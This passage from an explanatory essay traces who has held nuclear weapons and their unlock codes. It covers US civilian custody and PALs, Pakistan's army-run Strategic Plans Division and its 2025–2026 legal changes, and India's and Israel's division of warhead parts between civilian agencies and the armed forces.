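Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 technical manual shows the panel with its eight dials at zero and gives this as their normal setting. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, and the crew only had to turn a switch. In the 1978 manual, crews had to insert an unlock code. The manuals differ because in 1977, according to the Strategic Air Command's official history for that year, the command set out to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center. Crews would then receive the code only as part of a launch order.

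The two sides may have been arguing about different things. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the launch equipment. The zeros may have been only the dial positions, with the real code stored inside the panel. In that case the Air Force's denial was literally true, but it didn't address Blair's main point, which was that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The official history confirms this. The barrier to an unauthorized launch was the rule that two officers had to be present, watching each other.

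Blair had been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks since he left the service in 1974, but the official history attributes the change to an effort to save money. The command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while on duty. With only one officer awake, it needed a working lock to prevent an unauthorized launch.

### Who holds the code

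A PAL moves control of a weapon from the people who have it to the people who have the code, so it is a good defense against thieves, rebellious allies and officers acting alone if the code is kept away from the weapon. It also works for weapons on a runway or on a missile on alert, where separate civilian custody was impractical.

But the AEC's custodians had also belonged to a separate agency, and the PAL codes stayed with the armed forces. Bellovin's Columbia University history describes the codes as fairly widely distributed, though not to the commanders of individual weapons. Senior officers could get them. The government could have given the codes to a civilian agency, since Wiesner's locks would have worked the same way whoever held them. The obstacle, as Lemnitzer had described, was that if fewer places held the codes, an enemy could more easily destroy them all and leave the weapons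 locked. Any commander with advance authority to use nuclear weapons also needed a way to get the codes if Washington was destroyed.

The United States first offered to share its PAL technology with the Soviet Union in 1971, but Soviet officials were not interested. They relied mainly on people watching other people, although a former Soviet general has hinted that they also used technical controls.

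PALs are also less useful once a war has begun. American safeguards focus on preventing use before the president has authorized it, as War on the Rocks points out, but the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

Coded locks also cannot stop a president who orders a strike for no good reason, because the codes that unlock the weapons go out with the order. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, argued that restraining such a president would require major changes to the launch procedure. A civilian custodian would not have solved this problem either, because the AEC would have released the bombs on the president's order.

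## Did civilian custody restrain anyone?

From January 1947 until mid-1951, the Atomic Energy Commission held every complete American atomic bomb. Apart from short loans for training, the armed forces could not get one without the president's order. This restrained the armed forces, but it did not keep the arsenal small. It was probably also not a major reason the United States did not use atomic bombs during the Berlin blockade or the Korean War. President Truman did not want to use them, and his orders would very likely have been enough to prevent their use, whoever held them.

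### The size of the arsenal

The stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, with a civilian agency running production throughout.

At first, shortages kept the number of weapons down. On 3 April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn how few there were and that none was assembled. According to the Department of Defense history, the written report left the number blank, and AEC chairman David Lilienthal told him the figure aloud. A year later Truman in effect told the AEC to produce as much fissile material as its existing plants could. Most of the uranium came from one mine in the Belgian Congo, which supplied about 2,000 tons of concentrate a year. Canada and Colorado could add only a few hundred tons.

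The Sandstone tests of 1948 made mass production possible, and the military soon wanted far more bombs. General Nichols, head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, was thinking of thousands of bombs rather than hundreds, according to Hewlett and Duncan. Secretary of Defense Forrestal saw the bomb as a way to strengthen the country's defenses while Truman was holding down military spending.

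The new requirements reached the AEC on 26 May 1949. Lilienthal thought they were arbitrary and lacked solid military or political analysis. But he was in a poor position to argue for fewer bombs. That same day, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opened hearings on Senator Bourke Hickenlooper's charge that Lilienthal had mismanaged the agency. Hickenlooper later complained that the AEC should have made more progress on weapons. Lilienthal called its weapons record "a proud one," and the committee majority that cleared him listed the growing stockpile among the agency's achievements. The AEC's job was to make bombs, so its critics and defenders both judged it partly by how many it made.

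Truman had a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson review the military's weapons requirements. Lilienthal hoped this would let the AEC and the State Department examine the military's reasoning, but Johnson refused. He called the AEC the "producer" of weapons and the military the "consumer," and he would not let the producer help decide how many the consumer needed.

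The committee's draft report concluded that a large increase in production was in the national interest. Hewlett and Duncan explain that this conclusion came from the Department of Defense alone, and that the other two agencies had not seen the evidence for it. By then the United States had detected the first Soviet atomic test. On 5 October Lilienthal reluctantly agreed to send the report to Truman, who approved the expansion on the 19th. One new plant at the Oak Ridge uranium works could cost as much as $350 million. By 1953 the stockpile was almost seven times as large as in 1949.

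Custody of the bombs gave the AEC no say in how many the country should have. The military might have built even more if it had run the plants itself, but pressure for more bombs also came from civilians. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 act that put civilians in charge, was ready to argue in September 1949 that the nation could never have enough atomic bombs.

### The hydrogen bomb

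The AEC had another chance to restrain the arms race that autumn, when it had to advise Truman on the hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an atomic explosion to start a fusion reaction in heavy hydrogen, and in theory it could be any size.

On 30 October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Six of them called the bomb "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two present, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted other countries to join in renouncing it.

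The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. On 9 November 1949, David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman not to develop it at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and develop the bomb if that failed. Strauss then wrote to Truman separately, urging him to proceed "at the highest priority."

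The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word letter in favor of the bomb. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the scientists' advice. Truman treated it as confidential, so Lilienthal could not show it to the scientists. When the commissioners testified to the Joint Committee on January 27, they were no longer willing to defend the scientists' position. Truman decided in favor of the hydrogen bomb on January 31.

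The AEC had at least gained three months of debate. Lilienthal told Acheson that if the commission had supported the weapon in November, nobody would have considered the fundamental issues. He may well have been right, but the delay restrained very little, since Smyth thought work at Los Alamos had not slowed seriously.

Many of the hydrogen bomb's keenest supporters were civilians. The physicist Ernest Lawrence asked General Nichols to help get the Joint Chiefs to state a military requirement for it. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the scientists in October that the bomb's main advantage would be psychological.

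Most of this account comes from an official history. Richard Hewlett was the AEC's chief historian, and The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Duncan 1969* reports him saying that the agency's officials could change what he wrote. The book's description of the AEC losing both arguments is easier to believe because an official history might be expected to flatter the agency.

### Berlin and Korea

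Civilian custody could have helped prevent nuclear strikes in these conflicts by stopping an officer from using a bomb without orders, but no American officer is known to have tried to do so in either one. Custody could also have made the president slower to order a strike, because he would first have had to transfer the bombs from one agency to another.

Truman hardly needed civilian custody to restrain him during the Berlin crisis. At the end of the July 1948 meeting on custody, he said it was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around." His budget director, James Webb, said that in September Forrestal was pressing Truman hard to decide that the United States would use atomic bombs, without much success. Truman was refusing both to transfer the bombs to the military and to commit himself to using them. He had also shown restraint without a civilian custodian in August 1945, when he ordered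 a halt to the atomic bombing of Japan while the army still held the bombs.

Korea gives a slightly better test because custody changed during the war. When China intervened in late 1950, the AEC still held all the nuclear capsules, and they were in the United States, so any atomic strike would have had to wait for aircraft to bring them. From mid-1951 the air force had nine complete bombs. The war went on for two more years, and neither Truman nor Eisenhower used them. Wellerstein concludes in his book on Truman, as quoted by the Truman Library Institute, that Truman "plainly detested the idea of using atomic weapons."

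Britain also had some power to prevent an atomic strike. In December 1950 Truman promised its prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the United States would not launch atomic attacks from British bases without British permission, according to Wainstein and colleagues. Beyond that, he agreed only to inform Britain of a decision to use the bomb. But a Pentagon study that year found that the plan to bomb the Soviet Union depended heavily on those bases. In a war with the Soviet Union, the need for British consent could have been a more serious obstacle than the AEC, which would have handed over the bombs as soon as Truman told it to.

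Wellerstein nevertheless thinks civilian doubts about the bomb mattered. In his 2012 essay on the custody dispute, he writes that Truman and Lilienthal were right to be wary of the military's enthusiasm and to treat the bomb as something special. He suspects that a more casual attitude to atomic strikes could have been disastrous, especially in response to Soviet actions in Europe and Chinese actions in Asia. But he admits that the AEC did not keep the stockpile to a reasonable size and could not guarantee that the military would never misuse the weapons.

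The best evidence for Wellerstein's view is that treating the bomb as special affected military planning, because officers could not assume they would be allowed to use it. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that this forced them to prepare for four kinds of war, general and limited, each with and without nuclear weapons. On October 30 Eisenhower approved a policy that let them plan on using nuclear weapons whenever it made military sense. Four months earlier he had begun sending nuclear capsules overseas in military custody. The old caution about the bomb and civilian custody of it were weakening at the same time, as one would expect if Wellerstein is right. But Eisenhower made both changes, so they may simply reflect his views.

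Wellerstein's claim is also about attitudes, which did not always differ between civilians and the military. In March 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, told Lilienthal and others that the thought of using atomic bombs disturbed him greatly. Truman could have listened to such doubts and treated the bomb as special even if the army had guarded it. Civilian custody may have helped by reminding people that atomic bombs were different from other weapons, but it is hard to find a decision that would have been different without it.

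### What it cost in readiness

The military complained mainly that civilian custody would waste time in an emergency. In 1953 the AEC estimated that the president's order would take twelve minutes to pass through field offices and reach the storage plant, which Roger Kyes at the Pentagon thought optimistic. The estimate did not include the time the storage sites would then need to hand over the weapons.

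Kyes had a point, but civilian custody caused only some of this delay. Even if the military had held the bombs, the president would have had to give an order and someone would have had to pass it on. Civilian custody added the time needed to coordinate two agencies and transfer the weapons. A practice alert in 1955 showed that these steps could cause serious delays.

In 1948, assembling the bombs would have delayed an attack much longer than the thirty minutes Lilienthal allowed for a message from the president. Each bomb took 24 to 36 hours to assemble. The air force's war plan called for delivering 50 bombs in the first 46 days, and its two assembly teams would have needed 25 to 38 days just to put them together.

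General Kenney of the Strategic Air Command wanted the air force to control the stockpile. He also wanted a simpler bomb, more assembly teams and a stockpile of 200 bombs. The air force trained more teams, and by the following year it expected to assemble bombs much faster, although the AEC still had custody of all the bombs.

Even with enough assembled bombs, the air force would have had trouble using them. In February 1950 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group reported that supply shortages and expected bomber losses ruled out the full bombing offensive in the current war plan. The atomic part was feasible if the air force could get the bases, fuel and transport aircraft it needed. Britain would have needed thirty days' warning to set up antiaircraft defenses at its bases. Air force planners thought the atomic attacks alone would take about three months.

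Secrecy was probably a greater handicap than custody in the early years. Wellerstein notes that airmen needed a full FBI investigation before they could even look at a bomb casing. The army had also kept the bomb extremely secret during the war, so civilian control doesn't fully explain the secrecy.

### What one case can show

The American record shows that an arsenal can grow large under civilian custody. It also shows that military custody does not always lead to nuclear use, because the armed forces have held most of the weapons since 1958 and no president has used one in that time.

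It is much harder to say how much difference civilian custody made, because we can't observe what would have happened if the army had kept the bombs in 1947. Truman was also president for the whole period in which the AEC held every complete bomb. His dislike of the bomb may explain both why he kept it in civilian hands and why he did not use it in those years, in which case civilian custody and non-use would have coincided even if custody had no effect.

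The four and a half years of complete civilian custody were also too short a period to show whether it protected against a rare disaster. Even if military custody would have carried an alarmingly high risk, say a one-in-ten chance each year of an atomic bomb being used, the country would still have had about a 62 percent chance of getting through those years without a bomb being used.

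## How did Pakistan's army come to control its nuclear weapons?

A civilian politician, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started Pakistan's nuclear weapons program in 1972. The army took it over after overthrowing him in 1977. By law the prime minister now chairs the body that would decide on nuclear use, but a military-run organization, the Strategic Plans Division, stores the weapons, guards them, and plans how they would be used. In November 2025, a constitutional amendment formally put the army chief above the rest of the armed forces, including the forces that handle nuclear weapons.

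### From Bhutto to the generals

Bhutto wanted the bomb as early as 1965, when he was foreign minister. General Ayub Khan, the military ruler, refused because the country was too poor, according to Rajiv's (2014) review of Feroz Hassan Khan's book *Eating Grass*. Bhutto came to power after Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the war of 1971. On 20 January 1972 he met the country's scientists in Multan and started the program. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission did the early work under Munir Ahmad Khan, a civilian engineer, and the army became involved only after 1977.

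Pakistan's army gained control of the nuclear program when General Zia ul-Haq seized the government, whereas the US armed forces gained custody of nuclear weapons through two decades of requests and presidential orders. Scientists still built Pakistan's weapons. Zia played Munir Khan off against A. Q. Khan, who ran a rival laboratory that enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy.

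Much of this history depends on *Eating Grass* by Feroz Khan, who worked in the Strategic Plans Division and retired from the army as a brigadier. According to a review of the book, he interviewed scientists and officials with the approval of President Pervez Musharraf, a general, and the support of the division's head. Fair, a political scientist who studies Pakistan's army, wrote that the army and the intelligence agencies could not have commissioned a more convincing revisionist history. Khan's ties to the army and Fair's criticism are good reasons for caution about the book's account of how well the army has looked after the weapons. They matter less for its account of the program's origins, because it credits a politician whom Zia's government hanged.

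### What the prime ministers knew

Zia died in August 1988, and Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, became prime minister that December. President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a former civil servant who had long helped oversee the nuclear program, and the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, remained in charge of it. Bhutto later said they had shut her out and that she learned important details from a CIA briefing in Washington in 1989. Beg insisted that she had known everything. Both had motives for their accounts, since she wanted to distance herself from a program that had damaged relations with the United States, and he wanted her to share responsibility for it. When Ishaq Khan left office in 1993, he passed his oversight role to the army chief.

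Nawaz Sharif had a clearer part in at least one major decision. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, he ordered Pakistan's own tests and announced them to the country.

The best-known dispute concerns the Kargil war of 1999. Pakistani soldiers, whom the government at first described as Kashmiri militants, crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near the Indian town of Kargil. Sharif says that Musharraf, then the army chief, launched the operation without telling him, and that he heard about it from India's prime minister. Musharraf's memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, lists several earlier briefings where he says Sharif was told. The Pakistani journalist Nasim Zehra, in *From Kargil to the Coup*, dates Sharif's first detailed briefing to 17 May 1999, when the troops were already across the line. If Zehra is right, Sharif learned of the operation too late to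 prevent it.

The accounts also conflict over nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide, took notes when President Bill Clinton met Sharif in Washington on 4 July. Riedel wrote in 2002 that Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew his military was preparing nuclear missiles. In Riedel's account, Sharif seemed taken aback and later in the meeting denied having ordered the preparations. Musharraf called the idea of such preparations preposterous and wrote that Pakistan did not yet have an operational nuclear force.

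Riedel did not publish the intelligence behind Clinton's question, and Sharif, who needed Clinton's help to end the war, had good reason to look innocent. Kargil is therefore weak evidence that the army prepared nuclear weapons without the prime minister's knowledge, but better evidence that generals could take the country into war with a nuclear-armed neighbor before he understood what they were doing. In October 1999 Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf, and the army overthrew him.

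Later civilian leaders had trouble even speaking for the program. In 2008 President Asif Ali Zardari seemed to say in an interview that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons first. The military pushed back, according to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), part of a regular review of the arsenal for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In May 2024 Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the nuclear command, said flatly that Pakistan has no such policy. In 2021 Prime Minister Imran Khan, who chaired the body responsible for the arsenal, said he was "not sure whether we're growing" it. He may have been avoiding the question, since Pakistan never discloses the size of its stockpile.

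### The National Command Authority

Musharraf's government created that body, the National Command Authority, on 3 February 2000, less than four months after the coup. It used executive action, without a vote in parliament. According to an encyclopedia entry, *National Command Authority (Pakistan)*, the authority brought together committees on developing and using nuclear weapons, with the Strategic Plans Division as its staff. Kidwai, then a lieutenant general, was the division's first head.

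The authority's chair has changed since then. Under a 2007 ordinance, the president was chairman and the prime minister vice chairman, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. The other members were the ministers for foreign affairs, defense, finance and the interior, the three service chiefs, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee. Musharraf was then president. Zardari, a civilian, replaced him in 2008, though the Stimson Center says he sat only "nominally" at the top. NTI's *National Command Authority (NCA)* cites a press report that Zardari gave up the role to the prime minister in November 2009. Parliament put the authority into law the next year with the prime minister as chair. Five civilians, including the prime minister, sat alongside the four officers, so civilians had a majority on paper.

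The Strategic Plans Division does almost everything else. Its tasks include operational planning, weapon development, storage, budgets and arms control, according to a former official of the division quoted by Kristensen and colleagues. It controls the movements of all nuclear forces and would carry out any decision by the authority to use them. The army, navy and air force each have a strategic command that would deliver the weapons. The division, which the military runs, does the work that the United States once divided among the AEC, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project and the war planners of the Joint Chiefs.

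This arrangement separates the people who store the weapons from the people who would fire them, so a missile commander who wanted to act alone would need the division to release a warhead. But it does not divide control between soldiers and civilians. Khan, who wrote *Eating Grass*, also wrote a paper on Pakistan's nuclear command for the Nautilus Institute. In it he said that after the 2010 act the joint military headquarters and the division, acting on the prime minister's behalf, were the authority on all nuclear matters, in law and in fact.

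A prime minister who chaired a meeting on nuclear use would therefore depend on officers for the war plans, information about the state of the weapons and probably the news that prompted the meeting. He would also know that the army had removed several of his predecessors. Dominican Republic Post's *Why Pakistan overhauled its military command structure after five decades* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reports that Pakistan has had four coups and more than thirty years of direct military rule, and that no elected prime minister has completed a five-year term. Truman could refuse to hand over the bombs and expect American generals to obey, but a Pakistani prime minister would have to ask the army to return weapons it already has, with much less reason to expect obedience.

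This does not prove that the army would use a nuclear weapon against a prime minister's wishes. No attempt to do so has been confirmed, and the generals may see an advantage in having an elected leader share the decision. They also use meetings of the authority, the country's highest nuclear body, to send signals. During the four-day conflict with India in May 2025, the prime minister reportedly convened the authority on 10 May, after Indian strikes on Pakistani bases. The defense minister, who is a member, first played down the meeting and then said it had never happened. Outsiders still do not know whether the authority met that day.

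### Storage, codes and short-range missiles

Pakistani officials have long said that they keep their nuclear weapons disassembled. In 2013 Samar Mubarik Mund, a former director of the complex that develops the country's missiles, said that each warhead was in three or four parts at three or four locations, and that crews would assemble it "only at the eleventh hour."

The early American bomb was also kept in two parts, but the AEC held the nuclear capsule and the armed forces held the rest, so neither could assemble a bomb without the other. As far as outsiders know, the Strategic Plans Division controls all the parts of Pakistan's weapons. Storing them separately makes it harder for a thief, an extremist group or a disloyal officer to get a working bomb, but it doesn't stop the division or whoever commands it from assembling one.

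Nobody outside Pakistan can confirm that the weapons are still stored unassembled. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the stockpile at about 170 warheads, but they have less confidence in their figures for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear-armed countries because the government publishes so little. Most details come from retired officials speaking for themselves. Satellite images can show a new missile garrison but not whether it holds warheads. Kidwai's claim in 2024 that Pakistan has an "operationally ready nuclear capability" is consistent with storing the parts separately only if crews can assemble the weapons quickly.

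There is even less evidence about coded locks. Pakistani officials have said that their weapons have code locks of Pakistani design, which would serve the same purpose as American PALs, and that at least two people must take part in any sensitive step. In November 2007 The New York Times reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal but had decided not to share its own PAL technology. Pakistan therefore probably made the locks itself, and their quality is unknown. A two-person rule protects against one unstable or corrupt individual, but it works less well when the improper order comes from a superior to whom both people answer.

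Short-range missiles make all these precautions harder to maintain. Pakistan developed the Nasr, with a range of about 60 kilometers, to stop an Indian invasion on the battlefield. Kidwai said in 2015 that Pakistan expected India to attack within two to four days of a decision, with eight or nine brigades, or some 32,000 to 36,000 troops. In that time Pakistan would have to assemble the warheads, mount them on the missiles and drive the launchers close to the front. It would also have to send out the codes, or risk having the launchers overrun while still locked. Wiesner had faced the same problem in 1962 with the Davy Crockett, the small American battlefield missile for which he had no lock.

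Vipin Narang, a political scientist, argued in his work on regional nuclear powers that Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons early probably discourages Indian attacks, but only by weakening central control over the weapons. Christopher Clary, who had worked on South Asia at the Pentagon, distinguished in a 2010 paper between security in peacetime and in a crisis. Most of what Pakistan says about its safeguards describes peacetime. A warhead whose parts are stored in three heavily guarded buildings is much easier to secure than a finished one on a truck near the border. Pakistan has not said at what point in a crisis it would move from one to the other, or whether officers in the field could then fire without further orders.

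American officials worried for years about the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues write that officials had earlier been confident and grew concerned largely because of the battlefield weapons. They add that the Pentagon reportedly drew up plans to seize Pakistan's weapons if its government lost control of them. Such plans may have made matters worse, since an army that fears a raid has a reason to scatter its weapons and keep moving them. Official assessments have since softened. In 2018 the Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Pakistan was improving its nuclear security, and the agency's 2025 assessment mentioned the battlefield weapons without raising security risks.

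### What changed in November 2025

Until 2025 the division belonged to the joint headquarters, under the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee. The chairman coordinated the army, navy and air force but could not give them orders. The last chairman, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, was an army officer, but a separate army chief commanded the troops.

The 27th constitutional amendment abolished the chairman's post. It also made the army chief, currently Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces, and created a commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee the nuclear forces. Under amendments to the Army Act (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), the prime minister appoints this commander on the army chief's recommendation. The commander must be an army general. According to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, the prime minister can reappoint him for three years, again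 on the army chief's recommendation, and nobody can challenge the appointment in court. The European Union's asylum agency describes him as reporting through the army's chain of command.

The post apparently stayed empty for eight months. On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza to it, as reported in The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). Until then Raza had been chief of the general staff, a senior position at army headquarters under Munir.

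Parliament updated the nuclear law on 20 August 2026. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the chairman with the army chief throughout the 2010 act and backdates the change to 27 November 2025. A second law gives the chief of defence forces "operational command and control" of all three services, for which he answers to the federal government. The cabinet approved both bills that morning, and both houses passed them the same day. The opposition leader in the National Assembly, Mahmood Khan Achakzai, asked for two or three days to read them, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026), and his side then walked out.

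The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, so he keeps the formal right to decide on nuclear use. Nukta, a Pakistani news site, reported that the changes kept the oversight structures he leads. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) instead emphasizes Munir's "full command" over the Strategic Plans Division. Both descriptions can be true, because the prime minister can have the authority to order the weapons' use while Munir commands the people who hold them. It is less clear how General Raza and the division will share the work of custody.

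The new laws probably changed little about who would win a serious disagreement, since army chiefs had great informal power over nuclear policy long before 2025. But they removed some divisions within the military. The chairman and the army chief used to have separate seats on the authority, and one man now fills both roles. The heads of the navy and air force still have seats, but he commands their forces. He is also the prime minister's principal military adviser and recommends the general who runs the nuclear command. A prime minister who doubted the army chief's advice on using a nuclear weapon would now have few independent senior officers to consult.

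## How do India and Israel divide warheads between civilians and soldiers?

India and Israel both built nuclear weapons under civilian agencies that answered to the prime minister. By most accounts, for decades neither let its armed forces hold complete weapons in peacetime. In India, two agencies run by scientists are thought to hold the warhead parts, while the army, navy and air force hold the missiles and aircraft. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but employees of its nuclear agency reportedly keep the fissile cores. Both arrangements are harder to maintain with submarines, because a submarine on patrol cannot return to port for missing parts when a war starts.

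### Why India kept its armed forces out

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and had built nuclear weapons by about 1990. Prime ministers and a small circle of scientists ran the program, and the armed forces had little part in it. In his 2014 article *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, the political scientist Gaurav Kampani attributes the military's small role to secrecy. India's leaders feared that other governments would press them to give up the weapons, so they told very few people how far the work had gone.

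This secrecy made the weapons much less useful. To deliver a bomb, an air force must adapt aircraft to carry it, train pilots to drop it and teach ground crews to load it, all of which requires telling people about the bomb. Kampani found that India had no safe and reliable way to deliver its weapons until 1994–95. South Asian Voices' *Article Review* gives the date as possibly 1996. For roughly five years, India had bombs it could not count on delivering. American policymakers had assumed that India could field a working nuclear force whenever it chose and was holding back on principle.

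The gap in planning lasted longer. India tested nuclear weapons publicly in 1998, but until the Kargil war with Pakistan broke out in the summer of 1999, its political leaders had not set up the routines that would have made the weapons militarily usable. Such routines settle who moves a warhead, who fits it to the missile and how a crew checks that an order is genuine.

Kampani relied heavily on interviews with Indian planners and decision-makers, some of whom may have wanted to blame others for the delay, but the general finding is plausible. Civilian custody was probably not the main cause of the delay. The American armed forces held no complete bombs in 1948 either, but they were training assembly teams and writing war plans. India's leaders had kept both the weapons and much of the planning from their officers.

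### The command structure of 2003

A draft doctrine in 1999 placed the authority to release nuclear weapons "in the person of the Prime Minister of India," or designated successors, according to the text in Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*. On 4 January 2003 the Cabinet Committee on Security, a group of senior ministers, made the official arrangements public. The statement from the Prime Minister's Office (2003) describes a Nuclear Command Authority with two parts:

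- The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, is the only body that can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.
- The Executive Council, chaired by the national security adviser, supplies advice and carries out the Political Council's orders.

The ministers also approved the appointment of a military commander-in-chief for a Strategic Forces Command, which would "manage and administer all Strategic Forces." This gave the armed forces a formal place in the system. The Arms Control Association said when the structure was announced that it might have already existed in secret.

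The statement did not list the Political Council's other members or specify whether the prime minister could act without them. The ministers had approved "alternate chains of command" for retaliation but did not publish them. These chains were meant for the loss of the country's leader, a danger Eisenhower had dealt with by giving generals advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Doing that in India would contradict the statement's rule that only the civilian political leadership can authorize a nuclear strike.

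India also promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, though it kept the option of using them to answer a major chemical or biological attack. The promise makes it easier to keep weapons in pieces, because a country that plans only to retaliate can take hours to assemble them, as long as enough parts and enough people who can do the work survive the first attack.

### Three custodians

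The 2003 statement did not specify who held the warheads. In the arrangement analysts usually describe, the Department of Atomic Energy holds the fissile cores. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a network of laboratories under the defence ministry, holds the other warhead assemblies, including the explosives and firing systems. The armed services hold the aircraft and missiles.

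Before India could use a nuclear weapon, its atomic energy department would have to release a core, technicians would have to fit the core into DRDO's assembly, and a military unit would have to attach the finished warhead to a missile or load the bomb onto an aircraft. An officer who wanted to fire a weapon without orders would therefore need help from two other organizations, whereas the American capsule system of the early 1950s divided each bomb between the armed forces and one civilian agency.

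Keeping the parts separate also protects against accidents. In March 2022 India accidentally launched what appeared to be a conventional cruise missile, which landed 124 kilometers inside Pakistan. An accidental launch of a nuclear-capable missile could not cause a nuclear explosion if its warhead was in another building.

By 2021 there were signs that India no longer kept all its weapons this way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that former Indian officials had suggested some weapons meant for retaliation against Pakistan could be released "within seconds or minutes." That would be impossible if three organizations first had to bring the parts together. But it was unclear whether the warheads were always on their missiles, and former officials of a country that relies on deterrence have some reason to make its forces sound ready.

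### Canisters and submarines

The Agni-V, a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometers, travels in a sealed canister that protects it and lets the crew launch it quickly from a truck. A DRDO video of a January 2015 test showed the seal intact until launch, according to India's World, a foreign affairs magazine. A crew that launches from a sealed canister can't add a warhead first, so the warhead must already be inside when the canister is sealed.

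Whoever holds a canister with a warhead inside has a complete nuclear weapon, so the atomic energy department could no longer withhold the core, much as the American AEC could not withhold the core of a sealed-pit weapon. India could limit the problem by leaving most canisters without warheads until a crisis, by storing loaded ones under civilian guard, or by fitting coded locks. The test video shows that the missile can be launched from a sealed canister, but not which option India chose.

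Submarines make separation even harder. A missile submarine is valuable because it can hide at sea and retaliate after an attack has destroyed the forces on land. It can do this only if its weapons are ready to fire or the crew can assemble them on board. In either case, naval officers would have everything needed for a nuclear weapon, far from the civilian agencies. Any remaining civilian control would have to come from codes sent by radio or from civilian custodians living aboard.

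Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in November 2018 that India's first missile submarine, the *Arihant*, had completed a deterrence patrol, but he did not say whether its missiles had carried warheads. Clark (2026), in *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine*, reports that the third submarine has eight launch tubes, twice as many as each of the first two, and that experts expect a fourth to enter service in 2027.

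### Has India deployed warheads in peacetime?

Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that India may have begun to put a small number of warheads on one submarine for occasional patrols. They estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. Clark reports their figure for deployed warheads as 12 and notes that they attach "considerable uncertainty" to it.

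Each of India's first two submarines can carry 12 of the short-range K-15 missiles, so the estimate looks like one submarine's full load rather than a count of observed warheads. Kristensen and Korda base their judgment on the patrols and on India's use of canisters, which both suggest that India is moving toward keeping some warheads on their launchers.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published similar assessments. Its 2024 review, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), found that India appeared to be "pre-mating" some warheads with missiles in canisters. The 2026 edition also puts the arsenal at about 190 warheads, including more than 160 for operational launchers, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). Warheads assigned to launchers may still be in storage, so the figure of 160 is not an estimate of how many are deployed.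 The *Bulletin* and SIPRI assessments are not independent of each other, because Kristensen and Korda work on both.

The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi (CAPSS 2026) cautioned against reading too much into the SIPRI estimate. That is reasonable, since the Indian government has not confirmed it and early patrols could have been for training. But India is paying for a fleet whose main purpose requires armed missiles at sea, so it will probably deploy some warheads this way if it has not already. Even if the estimate is right, about 94 percent of the arsenal is still in storage.

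### The evidence about Israel

Israel has said since the mid-1960s that it will not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. It neither confirms nor denies having any. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has around 90 warheads. Earlier estimates ranged from fewer than 100 to 300.

Much of what outsiders know about who holds Israel's nuclear weapons comes from one historian, Avner Cohen of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In *Israel's NC3 Profile*, Cohen (2019) calls his account tentative and at times speculative, and he cites only personal knowledge for several important points. He also interviewed some of the main witnesses and helped write the most detailed study of the 1973 episode. His publications are the best available evidence, but they often repeat the same testimony.

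### A civilian program run from the prime minister's office

David Ben-Gurion, who was both prime minister and defense minister, secretly founded the Israel Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. He and Shimon Peres, the defense ministry's top administrator, kept the program civilian by housing it within the ministry but outside the army. Few elected politicians had any say in it, because the two men bypassed most of the cabinet, the parliament and the normal budget, and raised much of the early money from donors abroad.

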